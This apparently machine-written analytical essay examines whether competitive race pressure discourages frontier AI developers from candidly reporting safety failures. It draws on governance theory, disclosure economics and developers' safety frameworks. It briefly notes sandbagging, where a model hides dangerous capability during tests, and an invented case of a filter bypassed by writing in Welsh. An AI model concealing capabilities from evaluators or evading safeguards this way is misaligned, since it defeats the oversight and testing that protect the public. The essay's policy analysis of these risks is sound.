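# Race pressure and candid disclosure of safety failures by frontier AI developers

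## Why learning from safety frameworks depends on honest reporting

The companies that build the most capable AI systems largely write their own safety rules, and revise them as they learn what their models can do and which safeguards are effective. This arrangement works only if the companies tell others what went wrong. But they compete hard, and a company that admits a failure, or slows down to fix one, may lose customers, investors or staff to a rival. Race pressure is the loss a developer expects to suffer because rivals gain in this way. Candor means reporting a safety failure promptly, accurately and in enough detail for others to learn from it. It is hard to establish whether race pressure reduces candor, because outsiders cannot count the failures a company keeps hidden.

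Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at which the developer must add protections. A threshold might, for instance, be a level of skill at helping a novice make a biological weapon. To see whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs dangerous-capability tests designed to draw out the model's full abilities. Some developers also publish risk reports, which periodically assess the dangers of their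 models and the state of their safeguards.

"Safety failure" covers incidents, safeguards that did not work, test results showing more danger than expected, and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses matter because there are many of them. *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (Etienne, 2010) explains that safety researchers picture accidents as a pyramid, with a few disasters at the top and many minor events at the base, and hold that the two often share causes. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers share reports of near misses and actual harms with governments, independent experts and each other. It noted that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use.

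### Governing by trial and revision

This kind of rule-making is called experimentalist governance. *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998) describes regulated organisations as free to try the solutions they prefer, in return for giving the regulator information that it uses to develop standards for everyone. The more familiar approach, in which an agency writes a fixed rule and checks compliance, requires someone to know in advance what a good rule would be, and nobody knows that for frontier models.

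Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, identified four elements of the idea. First, central and local bodies and other stakeholders set broad goals and provisional measures of progress. Second, the local bodies (here, the developers) pursue the goals in their own way. Third, as a condition of that freedom, they report regularly and submit to peer review, which compares their results with those of others who tried different approaches. Fourth, the participants revise the goals, measures and procedures based on the review.

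American nuclear power is the early example closest to frontier AI. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its staff collect reports of trouble from every plant, separate the harmless disruptions from the dangerous ones, trace the causes and circulate the lessons. Inspectors, several of them on loan from other utilities, then visit each plant to see whether it has acted on the lessons. Dorf and Sabel record that emergency shutdowns per reactor fell by 80 percent between 1980 and 1990, though other things changed after Three Mile Island too, so not all of the decline can be credited to the institute. American utilities of that period also mostly sold power in their own territories, so a plant that admitted a problem lost few customers to another, whereas frontier developers sell to the same customers.

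Frontier AI safety frameworks give companies discretion and allow for revision, but they provide for much less reporting and review. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain provisions for updating them, while only nine set capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the best was 34 percent. The paper found that companies often gave themselves discretion with phrases like "may consider", and that some had weakened commitments from one version to the next without clear justification. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company made such a change because it learned something or because it found the commitment inconvenient.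 Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to companies for improving their own practice than to outsiders for holding companies to account.

### One failed safeguard, four steps

An invented case illustrates the harm of not reporting safety failures. Developers A, B and C all have models that could, without safeguards, help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. All three want to prevent novices from getting meaningful help, and they measure progress by how many of 1,000 dangerous test requests a safeguard blocks. A installs a filter, a much smaller model that reads conversations and cuts off the dangerous ones. B trains its model to refuse. C sells access only to laboratories it has vetted. A's filter blocks 990 of the test requests, and B's model refuses 930.

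Then an engineer at A notices that a user writing in Welsh has been getting detailed answers. The user is a curious student, and no harm results. A repeats the test in Welsh and other less common languages, and the filter, which was trained almost entirely on English, blocks 400 of 1,000. B's larger model handles Welsh well and would refuse 850, though B has never had a reason to check. A publishes the figure of 990 but not the incident or the later result.

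The near miss revealed a fault in the test, which counts only English requests. If A had reported the near miss, the three developers could have added other languages. Because A did not, all three will keep using a test that misses the problem.

A had discretion to choose a filter because nobody knew which safeguard would work best, and A's experience was supposed to help settle that. A has now found a defect in its filter and kept the finding to itself. If C later adds a similar filter, C's will have the same defect, and C may discover it through someone more dangerous than a student. Dorf and Sabel make a related point about pollution permits, which give a firm reason to hoard what it learns about cutting emissions. The secrecy is rational for the firm, but society pays for the same discovery several times.

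*Reporting and peer review.* The reviewers compare A's 990 with B's 930 and rank A first. In Welsh, A's figure is 400 and B's is 850, but the reviewers have no way to see this. If B has also disclosed a smaller failure, it looks even worse, and the more honest company is penalized.

Dorf and Sabel favour "rolling best-practice" rules, under which the best method found so far becomes, after a grace period, the minimum for everyone. A's filter is the best method according to the published figures, so B must now match it. If B replaces its refusals with a copy of that filter, obeying the rule makes it less safe. Under a fixed rule, A's silence would not have made B less safe.

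Rolling rules give companies a reason to reveal what they know, since a firm whose method becomes the standard gains an advantage over rivals who must catch up. But this advantage comes from revealing a success. A developer that reports a broken safeguard gains nothing comparable, and its potential losses depend on the economics of disclosure.

Honest reporting also doesn't guarantee that anyone learns. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) treats incident reporting as the foundation of regulation where neither the firms nor the regulator can foresee the hazards, but its main case is disappointing. In November 2004, an incident on Norway's Snorre A oil platform came close to disaster. The regulator knew about it and demanded improvements. In May 2010, gas surged up a well in the Gullfaks field, and only a favourable wind dispersed it. The two events involved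 strikingly similar failures in handling information, and the reforms made in between had apparently created new confusion.

### The penalty default

Dorf and Sabel expected evasion from anyone likely to compare badly, and they relied mainly on embarrassment to overcome it. In their account, some participants will want to learn and will publish their results, and the public served by the others will then ask why it is getting less. That puts pressure on a participant who refuses to take part, but not on A, which takes part and looks excellent.

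Dorf and Sabel's own account of American toxic-chemical reporting shows the gap. A 1986 law required plants to publish estimates of the toxic substances they released. Plants could be penalized for filing nothing, but not for filing inaccurate figures. Investors marked down the shares of companies that ranked badly. Managers could respond by cutting pollution or, as Dorf and Sabel acknowledge, by adjusting the estimates in their favor.

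Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) write in *Learning from Difference* that without some sanction, participants may take part only superficially or manipulate what they report to look good. Their remedy is the penalty default, an idea they take from the contract scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. For example, if the law makes a seller who breaks a contract liable only for losses the seller could have foreseen, a buyer who would be ruined by a late delivery has a strong reason to say so beforehand. The rule may not be the one most buyers and sellers would have chosen, but it pushes the party with the information to disclose it.

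In regulation, a penalty default is a fallback that takes effect if the parties fail to cooperate and that they all like less than cooperating. Sabel and Zeitlin's example is the Florence forum, where European regulators and electricity companies worked out common rules from 1998. When talks stalled, the European Commission threatened to use its powers under competition law. The threat worked in large part because the companies knew that competition law could not produce good technical rules for a power grid. De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, find the same mechanism behind the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. In its early years, governments faced possible trade sanctions, and the European Union could penalise member states that failed to report required data.

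Frontier AI has only the beginnings of a penalty default. Stelling and colleagues describe the two main legal candidates. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. What counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The fine also gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks, so that they have little to violate. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to supplying a framework to the EU's AI Office. This is closer to a penalty default, because a developer that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act in some other, less predictable way, but it is still far from an outcome that every developer dreads. A harsh enough fallback might be a ban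 on releasing any new model without a regulator's approval, lifted for developers that share their failures.

In the Florence forum, everyone could see who was obstructing, but a developer that omits a failure from its risk report looks just like one that had no such failure. The threat would therefore have to apply to concealment as well as refusal, and someone would have to be able to detect the concealment. Laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state have the same problem.

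De Burca and colleagues acknowledge that experimentalism does badly where the parties sharply conflict over who gains and loses, where no penalty default is available or effective, and where the consequences of a wrong answer are severe and irreversible. Frontier AI comes close to fitting that description. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would rule out the slow learning from accidents that made older industries safer. That makes near misses and bad test results more valuable, but they are also the failures a developer can most easily keep to itself.

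### Three kinds of silence

When outsiders hear nothing about a failure, the silence may have begun in quite different places.

A company may not know about its own safety failures. General Motors took a decade to identify a fatal interaction between its airbags and a faulty ignition switch, and Sabel and colleagues attribute the delay to defects in the company's systems for detecting errors. People can also misread an event they witness. Research that Etienne reviews suggests that organisations often interpret a near miss as a success because nothing bad happened. With AI, the model itself might conceal a dangerous capability during a test, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging.

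Sometimes a person in the company knows about a safety problem, but the information goes no further. BP's Texas City refinery had eight similar incidents before its 2005 explosion. According to Etienne, nobody had reported three of them, and the company had investigated only two. The nuclear institute guards against this by giving its findings directly to a utility's chief executive and board, so that managers cannot soften the criticism before it reaches them.

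Finally, the company's leaders may know about a failure and keep it from outsiders. Etienne studied a French chemical plant whose managers told researchers about two production incidents that the plant had not reported to its regulator. Regulators depend almost completely on the firm to learn of events that, as he puts it, have "neither loud bang nor smoke". A firm that stays silent may not be acting in bad faith, since people can honestly disagree about what counts as reportable. British companies gave the country's Health and Safety Commission several reasons for their reluctance to report. They found the rules too complex, did not want scrutiny from inspectors, and feared a disadvantage in bidding for contracts, though only this last reason is race pressure.

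Race pressure can contribute to safety failures going unreported in several ways. A developer in a hurry tests less and so finds fewer failures, an engineer may not raise a doubt in the week before a launch, and an executive may withhold a result for fear of how a rival will use it. All of this also happens in industries with little or no race pressure, so a lack of reports is poor evidence of such pressure on its own. The right remedy depends on why a failure went unreported. A legal duty to report doesn't help with failures that nobody noticed, and it could even give a developer a reason not to look for them. Protection for employees who speak up helps most when some people in the company know about a failure but its senior leaders don't.

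The same questions therefore apply to every case, whether an AI incident of 2026 or a driverless-car crash. Who knew what, and when? What did outsiders learn, and what did the company withhold? What reason did it give? Does competition explain the gap in disclosure, or would legal caution, security concerns, embarrassment or ignorance explain it just as well?

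## When a developer gains by keeping quiet about a failure

Keeping quiet about a bad test result should not help a developer whose customers are suspicious enough. A developer with a good result has good reason to publish it, so customers can treat silence as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of this argument in 1981, and Verrecchia (2001) describes it in the survey *Essays on Disclosure* as the basis of nearly all later research on the subject. Much of that research is about why companies stay silent anyway. The economists mostly had earnings and share prices in mind, but the same reasoning applies to safety results.

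### Why silence should unravel

Suppose each developer has tested its safeguards and knows their quality, v, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Customers see v only if the developer publishes it. They value the developer at v if it publishes, and at the average v of all the silent developers if it doesn't.

If nobody published, customers would value every developer at 0.5, and any developer above 0.5 would do better by publishing. Once those developers publish, the silent ones range from 0 to 0.5 and customers value them at 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 publishes too. In the next round the value falls to 0.125, and so on until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling, and it happens without any law as long as customers are sceptical.

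Customers' suspicion of silence pushes a developer to disclose its results only if publishing costs nothing, customers know that the developer has a result, and the published result must be true. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that an auditor or the threat of lawsuits might keep published results truthful, but frontier developers run and grade many of their own tests. Vagueness alone is less of a problem. If a developer may be vague but may not lie, and claims that its filter blocks "at least 80 percent" of dangerous requests, a sceptical customer assumes 80, so a developer with a better figure will give it. If developers can lie without penalty, customers learn only part of the truth at best, and only when their interests are close enough to the developer's.

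Unraveling is often incomplete even where the information is easy to check. *Silence is Safest* (2018) reports that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. The highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings either. So a customer who always assumed the worst about a school or restaurant that didn't disclose would sometimes be badly wrong.

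### A price on publishing

In 1983 Verrecchia added a cost, c, that a company pays whenever it discloses. A developer with result v now publishes only if v − c is at least the value customers would assign it if it stayed silent. If a developer with result t is indifferent, everyone below t stays silent. Their average result is t/2, so t − c = t/2 and t = 2c.

When c is 0.1, the worst 20 percent of developers stay silent. A developer at exactly 0.2 gets the same payoff either way, 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by publishing and 0.1 by keeping quiet. When c is 0.2, the worst 40 percent stay silent, and when c is 0.5 or above, nobody publishes.

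Customers here value the silent developers correctly on average, but they cannot tell a developer at 0.02 from one at 0.18. Nobody outside learns what went wrong either, and that is the bigger loss for anyone hoping to learn from failures, because the developers with the worst failures are the ones that say nothing.

Race pressure plausibly raises c, but to keep A quiet, the cost has to come from publishing itself. Suppose a rival goes after A's customers whenever it believes that A's safeguards are weak. The rival also forms a belief about A when A is silent, and if it assumes the worst, A gains nothing by silence. Verrecchia makes a similar point about models of two competing firms, where a rival's interpretation of silence can push the informed firm into full disclosure. Publishing could plausibly impose costs on A in several ways. Rivals can learn how a filter works from a detailed account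 of its failure. Their salespeople can show a customer a published failure, whereas a suspicious silence is harder to use in a sales pitch. Writing the report also takes engineers away from the next model.

Economists also disagree about whether more competition means less disclosure. In a survey of the literature, Verrecchia reports claims that competition encourages disclosure in models where a newcomer is deciding whether to enter the market, but inhibits it in models where both firms are already selling. Frontier developers already sell against each other, so the second result looks closer to their situation, but Verrecchia warns that results in this literature are highly sensitive to the assumptions.

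c is a pure loss to the developer, because customers judge the developer correctly on average whether or not it publishes. Smith notes that a firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. But the public may not see c as a waste. If c arises because rivals learn something they can use, others benefit from the disclosure, and helping them learn from a safety failure may be the whole purpose of reporting it.

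### Doubt about whether there is a result

Developers may hide bad results even when publishing them costs nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold news that would move their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One reason is that outsiders don't know whether the managers have any news.

Suppose that only a share p of developers have tested their safeguards, and that a developer that hasn't tested cannot prove it. The silent group is now a mixture. Some developers have no result, and their average quality is 0.5. Others have a result below t and are hiding it, and their average is t/2. A developer at the threshold is indifferent when t equals the average of the whole silent group:

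t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

The solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p.

If three quarters of developers have tested, s is 0.5 and t is 1/3. A third of the developers with results hide them, which is 25 percent of all developers. Customers cannot tell these developers from the 25 percent that never tested. If 96 percent have tested, t falls to 1/6, and 16 percent of all developers hide a result and look the same to customers as the 4 percent that never tested. If 99 percent have tested, 9 percent of all developers still hide a result.

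The share of all developers that hide a result is s(1 − s), which is highest when p is 0.75. As testing spreads through an industry, it therefore produces more hidden results until three quarters of developers test, although developers disclose most of the new results.

None of this depends on rivals, since a developer with no competitors would hide exactly the same results, and the remedy is also different. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. A developer could announce each dangerous-capability test before running it, or an outside evaluator could confirm that a test took place without giving the result. Silence about the result would then look as bad as it does in the original argument. This doesn't help with incidents, which nobody can announce in advance.

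### The incentive not to test

When customers can't tell who has tested, a developer has reason to test in private, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. At p = 0.75, customers value a silent developer at 1/3. A developer that tests has a one-in-three chance of a result it will hide, which leaves it valued at 1/3, and a two-in-three chance of a result it will publish, which gives it an average value of 2/3. Its expected value from testing is therefore 5/9, which is 0.22 more than if it doesn't test.

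If a law makes every developer publish whatever it finds, and all of them obey, silence means only that a developer hasn't tested. Customers therefore value a silent developer at 0.5. A developer that tests also gets 0.5 on average, so it gains nothing from testing, and the cost of the test is enough to deter it. A duty to report known failures, without a duty to look for them, can therefore discourage testing.

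The same temptation appears when publishing is costly and customers know that every developer has tested. With c at 0.1, 80 percent of developers publish, so a developer that hasn't yet seen its result expects to pay 0.08. It would save that amount if it could show that it had no result. Verrecchia similarly reports that a manager can do best by committing to stay uninformed.

The arithmetic treats safety quality as fixed, so it leaves out the best reason to test, which is that the developer can find and repair a fault before anyone gets hurt. It also assumes that customers regard an untested developer as average, when they might reasonably suspect it of carelessness. However, a developer that knew of a danger and released its model anyway may be in a worse legal position than one that never looked. Race pressure matters too, because a repair takes time and could delay a launch.

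### Whether to report an incident

An incident differs from a test result because other people may know about it, such as a user who got past a safeguard or an employee who saw the logs. The developer then has to weigh what it would lose by reporting the failure against the chance that others discover it anyway.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer 100 in lost business, legal fees and staff time, while keeping quiet costs 300 if others find out. If the chance of discovery is q, silence costs 300q on average, so it is cheaper than reporting whenever q is below 1/3. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how the incentive to keep quiet depends on the cost of reporting, the cost of being found out and the chance of discovery.

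| Situation | Cost of reporting | Cost if others find out | Silence pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 300 | 0.33 |
| Race adds 50 to both costs | 150 | 350 | 0.43 |
| Safe harbor halves the original reporting cost | 50 | 300 | 0.17 |
| Safe harbor and race together | 100 | 350 | 0.29 |
| Race adds 50 to reporting and 200 to discovery | 150 | 500 | 0.30 |

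A safe harbor, a legal promise not to punish a report made under set conditions, cuts the threshold in half. The best-known example is aviation's immunity for people who report their own errors. But a safe harbor doesn't stop customers from leaving for a rival, and including the race raises the threshold most of the way back to its original level.

Race pressure favours silence only if it adds more than a third as much to the cost of reporting as to the cost of discovery, because the developer's cost of reporting started at a third of its cost of discovery. If rivals can exploit a cover-up far more than an honest report, as in the last row, competition makes candor slightly more attractive. Which case is more realistic is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a developer selling to banks and one selling to teenagers.

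Timing favours silence because the loss from a report comes now, while the loss from discovery comes later, if at all. If the developer discounts the later loss by a third, the 300 becomes 200, and it gains by keeping quiet as long as the chance of discovery is below one half. The executive who decides may discount the later loss even more. Verrecchia observes that a manager may not be around in the future.

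A developer has less reason to report a near miss. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone outside learns about the Welsh-speaking student who got past developer A's filter. Silence costs 30 on average and reporting costs 100, so even the safe harbor in the table isn't enough. The developer would be better off reporting only if reporting cost less than 30, discovery cost more than 1,000, or discovery were much more likely. Outside evaluators and employees who feel free to speak can make discovery more likely. Without them, the public will tend to hear about failures that would have come out anyway.

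### What rivals do with what they learn

The discussion so far has covered only the customers a developer can lose to rivals. What rivals learn about each other could also change how carefully they work, and there is a well-known argument that they are safer knowing less. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can get ahead by choosing less safety. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success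 is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, skill counts for more than cutting corners. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the chance is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42 percent. The leader always wins in that case, but it has to cut precautions to stay in front when the other team is close behind.

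Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, but more information doesn't always raise the risk. With enmity and maximum capability both set to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, 78 percent when each team knows only its own, and 67 percent when all capabilities are public. Ignorance is still safest in this case, but if teams already know their own capabilities, sharing them lowers the risk.

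The argument concerns information about capabilities, which only partly overlaps with information about safety failures. Rivals can learn how capable an AI model is from a test result showing that it can help design a pathogen, but they learn almost nothing about its capabilities from news that a filter fails in Welsh. So the argument gives developers some reason to keep capability scores from rivals, but very little reason to keep quiet about a broken safeguard.

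Even for capabilities, the conclusion depends on how the race is modelled. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but more when they discover the race is close. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a benefit in openness. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, and once the leading firm's capability outruns safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Under some conditions, each holds back because it can see what the other is doing and respond. If capabilities stay hidden inside a company until release, a firm that speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Frontier developers respond to each other all the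 time, which is a reason to give Fudenberg and Koh's model more weight on this point than that of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to anything.

Neither model covers how people react to news of a rival's carelessness. The closest evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward in the race, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, but found no significant difference. In exploratory analyses, participants were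 more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. They were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it.

If developers behave like this, a report that a leading rival skipped its tests could tempt others to skip theirs. But participants always saw what their opponent had chosen, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved if those choices had been secret. They also didn't see the setbacks until the race was over. A real failure report describes the damage along with the shortcut, which might discourage others from taking the same shortcut.

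### Other ways to keep a failure out of sight

A developer can avoid bad news without hiding a finished report. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall (2025) draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort the ways of doing this into four practices. The Welsh filter can illustrate all four.

- *Information generation* is influence over what research people do and how. The developer pays for tests in English only.
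- *Information visibility* is control over who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside. The Welsh figures stay with the team that runs the filter.
- *Perceived credibility* concerns how far others trust the evidence. Managers dismiss the Welsh test as informal and too small to mean much.
- *Information acknowledgment* concerns whether the company recognises the risk at all. Its risk report never mentions less common languages.

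This classification describes what firms could do and their incentives to do it, but it doesn't establish that frontier developers do it. It is still useful because a disclosure law usually covers only the second practice on the list, visibility, and often only visibility to outsiders. Ezell and Bucknall's policy options are broader. Mandatory experiments would address the incentive not to test. Outside risk assessments and protection for people who report risks would make discovery more likely, while changes to liability rules and broader legal privileges could reduce the legal risk of looking for a problem and admitting to it.

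According to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), tobacco companies had data showing harm, concealed it and made fraudulent claims about safety for about fifty years, and AI developers will face similar incentive problems. The comparison needs some care because cigarette makers all sold much the same hazard, and an admission by one would have damaged demand for all of them. Fear of lawsuits and of smokers quitting therefore seems enough to explain their silence.

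### Telling race pressure from other motives

A rough way to separate the motives for keeping quiet is to ask which would remain if the developer had no rivals. Fear of legal liability would remain, and so would much of the fear of embarrassment, although embarrassment becomes race pressure when customers switch to another developer because of it.

Security hazards would also remain, because a precise account of how someone got past a safeguard is useful to the next attacker. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) treats the spread of dangerous capabilities and race dynamics between developers as separate risks of sharing capability test results, and argues that government institutes should protect the information in proportion to the risk. This suggests a way to check a developer's stated reasons for withholding details. Developers say that some details redacted from their risk reports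 are too dangerous to publish or would help rivals. A developer with either concern can still give the details to a body that will keep them secure. If it withholds them there too, liability or embarrassment becomes a more likely explanation.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, warns that sharing quickly loses value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It does not indicate how much each fear matters.

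There is some testimony from inside the companies, mostly about research papers. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that its author calls speculative in places, collects accounts from current and former staff. A former policy researcher at OpenAI found it much harder to publish work on a problem without also offering a solution. Steven Adler, a former employee, met pushback on work that drew attention to extreme risks, but Leo Gao, a researcher there, thought most such work did get published. The evidence of race pressure is clearest for Google DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and former researchers said it was especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than their models. Even so, the essay suggests that ordinary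 reasons, such as a lack of time to write up results, probably account for most unpublished safety work.

### The case that candor pays

Companies publish bad news more often than these theories predict. Smith cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) that voluntary-disclosure models cannot account for the number of bad-news forecasts managers issue. One explanation is the threat of lawsuits over late disclosure. Another is that managers who admit bad news gain a reputation for being forthcoming.

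The model with doubt about testing gives a rough estimate of what such a reputation is worth. At p = 0.75, customers value a silent developer at 1/3, because half of the silent developers are hiding a bad result. If customers trusted one developer to publish everything, they would assume it had no result when it was silent, and value it at 1/2. Trust therefore raises its value by 1/6 whenever it has nothing to report. But it must also publish the bad results it would otherwise have hidden, which lowers its value by 1/6 on average each time. A developer has no result a quarter of the time and a bad one a quarter of the time, so the gain and the loss cancel out exactly.

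Disclosing a failure benefits a developer more than keeping quiet only if the resulting trust brings something beyond a fairer valuation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that greater transparency about risk management can make frontier development safer and cheaper. Corporate customers may pay more for a supplier that tells them about faults early, and regulators may treat it more leniently. But *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that a company that sells itself as the only safe developer has a reason to keep its best safety methods from everyone else.

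A good reputation also takes years to benefit a developer. A developer that expects to sell to the same customers for a decade can tolerate a few embarrassing reports, but one that believes its next model will decide its future has much less reason to care about its reputation in ten years. Race pressure can therefore make candor less rewarding as well as more damaging to the developer.

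## Framework clauses that depend on what competitors do

The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic both contain competitor-contingent clauses, provisions whose force depends on what rival developers do. Such a clause can change what a developer loses by admitting that its model has become dangerous. It also makes the developer's obligations depend on facts that a rival may prefer to hide.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

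OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models, so it promised to halt development of any such model until it had.

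The clause concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a developer's model adds, given the risk that other developers' models already pose. If a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
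- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases such a system. The framework itself also covers a rival that is still developing one, and development would be much harder to confirm than a release.

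A hypothetical example shows the appeal and the main weakness of the marginal-risk argument. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent without AI, 5 percent if one model without safeguards is available, and 5.5 percent if two are. If developer D has already released such a model, developer A adds only half a percentage point by dropping its own safeguards, and might call that too little to matter. Once A's model is out, D can make the same argument about its own, yet the two models together add 4.5 points. Marginal risk is a reasonable measure of what one developer can change by itself, but it leaves neither developer responsible for most of the increase.

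The fourth condition requires A to stay more protective than D, but D's level of protection still determines how far A can drop. If D blocks 300 of 1,000 dangerous test requests and A blocks 990, the condition would let A drop to 301. A also has to make the comparison with whatever figures it has. Suppose a rival blocks 600 requests in every language, and A weakens its filter until it blocks 700 in English, without knowing that it blocks only 400 in Welsh. A could sincerely report that it was still the more protective of the two.

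Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Before a release, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other developers' models, using public evidence about their safeguards. This can make weaker safeguards look sufficient without any formal adjustment, so the four conditions would not apply. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarize it.

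### Whether OpenAI has used it

OpenAI has probably never used the clause, since using it requires a public acknowledgment and none is known. The framework's hardest test came in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra, an upcoming model, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

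OpenAI paused some of its training instead of citing a rival and relaxing its rules. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and continued with smaller ones. Whether this amounted to the promised halt is debatable, because OpenAI had found only that Astra might be over the threshold. A rival that doesn't monitor its models, as OpenAI's new safeguards require, also saves computing power. OpenAI reports that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used by the activity it monitors.

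In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety commitments, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Sixteen months later OpenAI had a model that might be Critical and was still using the old framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was under way. In September OpenAI was still assessing Astra against the framework's Critical threshold while preparing to release it.

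A developer that finds its framework too strict can rewrite it without meeting any of the clause's four conditions, so the clause is quite demanding by comparison. OpenAI's 2026 rewrite may well produce stricter rules, since the company had already tightened its monitoring and security, but outsiders will need to compare the new text with the old to find out.

Using the clause probably has only minor legal consequences. OpenAI designates a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California law and its public summary under the European code of practice. California's fine for a developer that breaks its own framework therefore seems to apply to that document, under which OpenAI will not release a model with unacceptable remaining risk until further measures reduce the risk. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it as OpenAI's own policy. Anthropic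 similarly separates its legal compliance documents from its voluntary policy.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. The company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which in practice meant pausing if safeguards lagged behind capabilities.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Since version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, the company has no longer promised to meet the industry recommendations on its own.

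Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans differ most for AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its safeguards and publish the results. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risks from such models, but does not guarantee how safe they will be.

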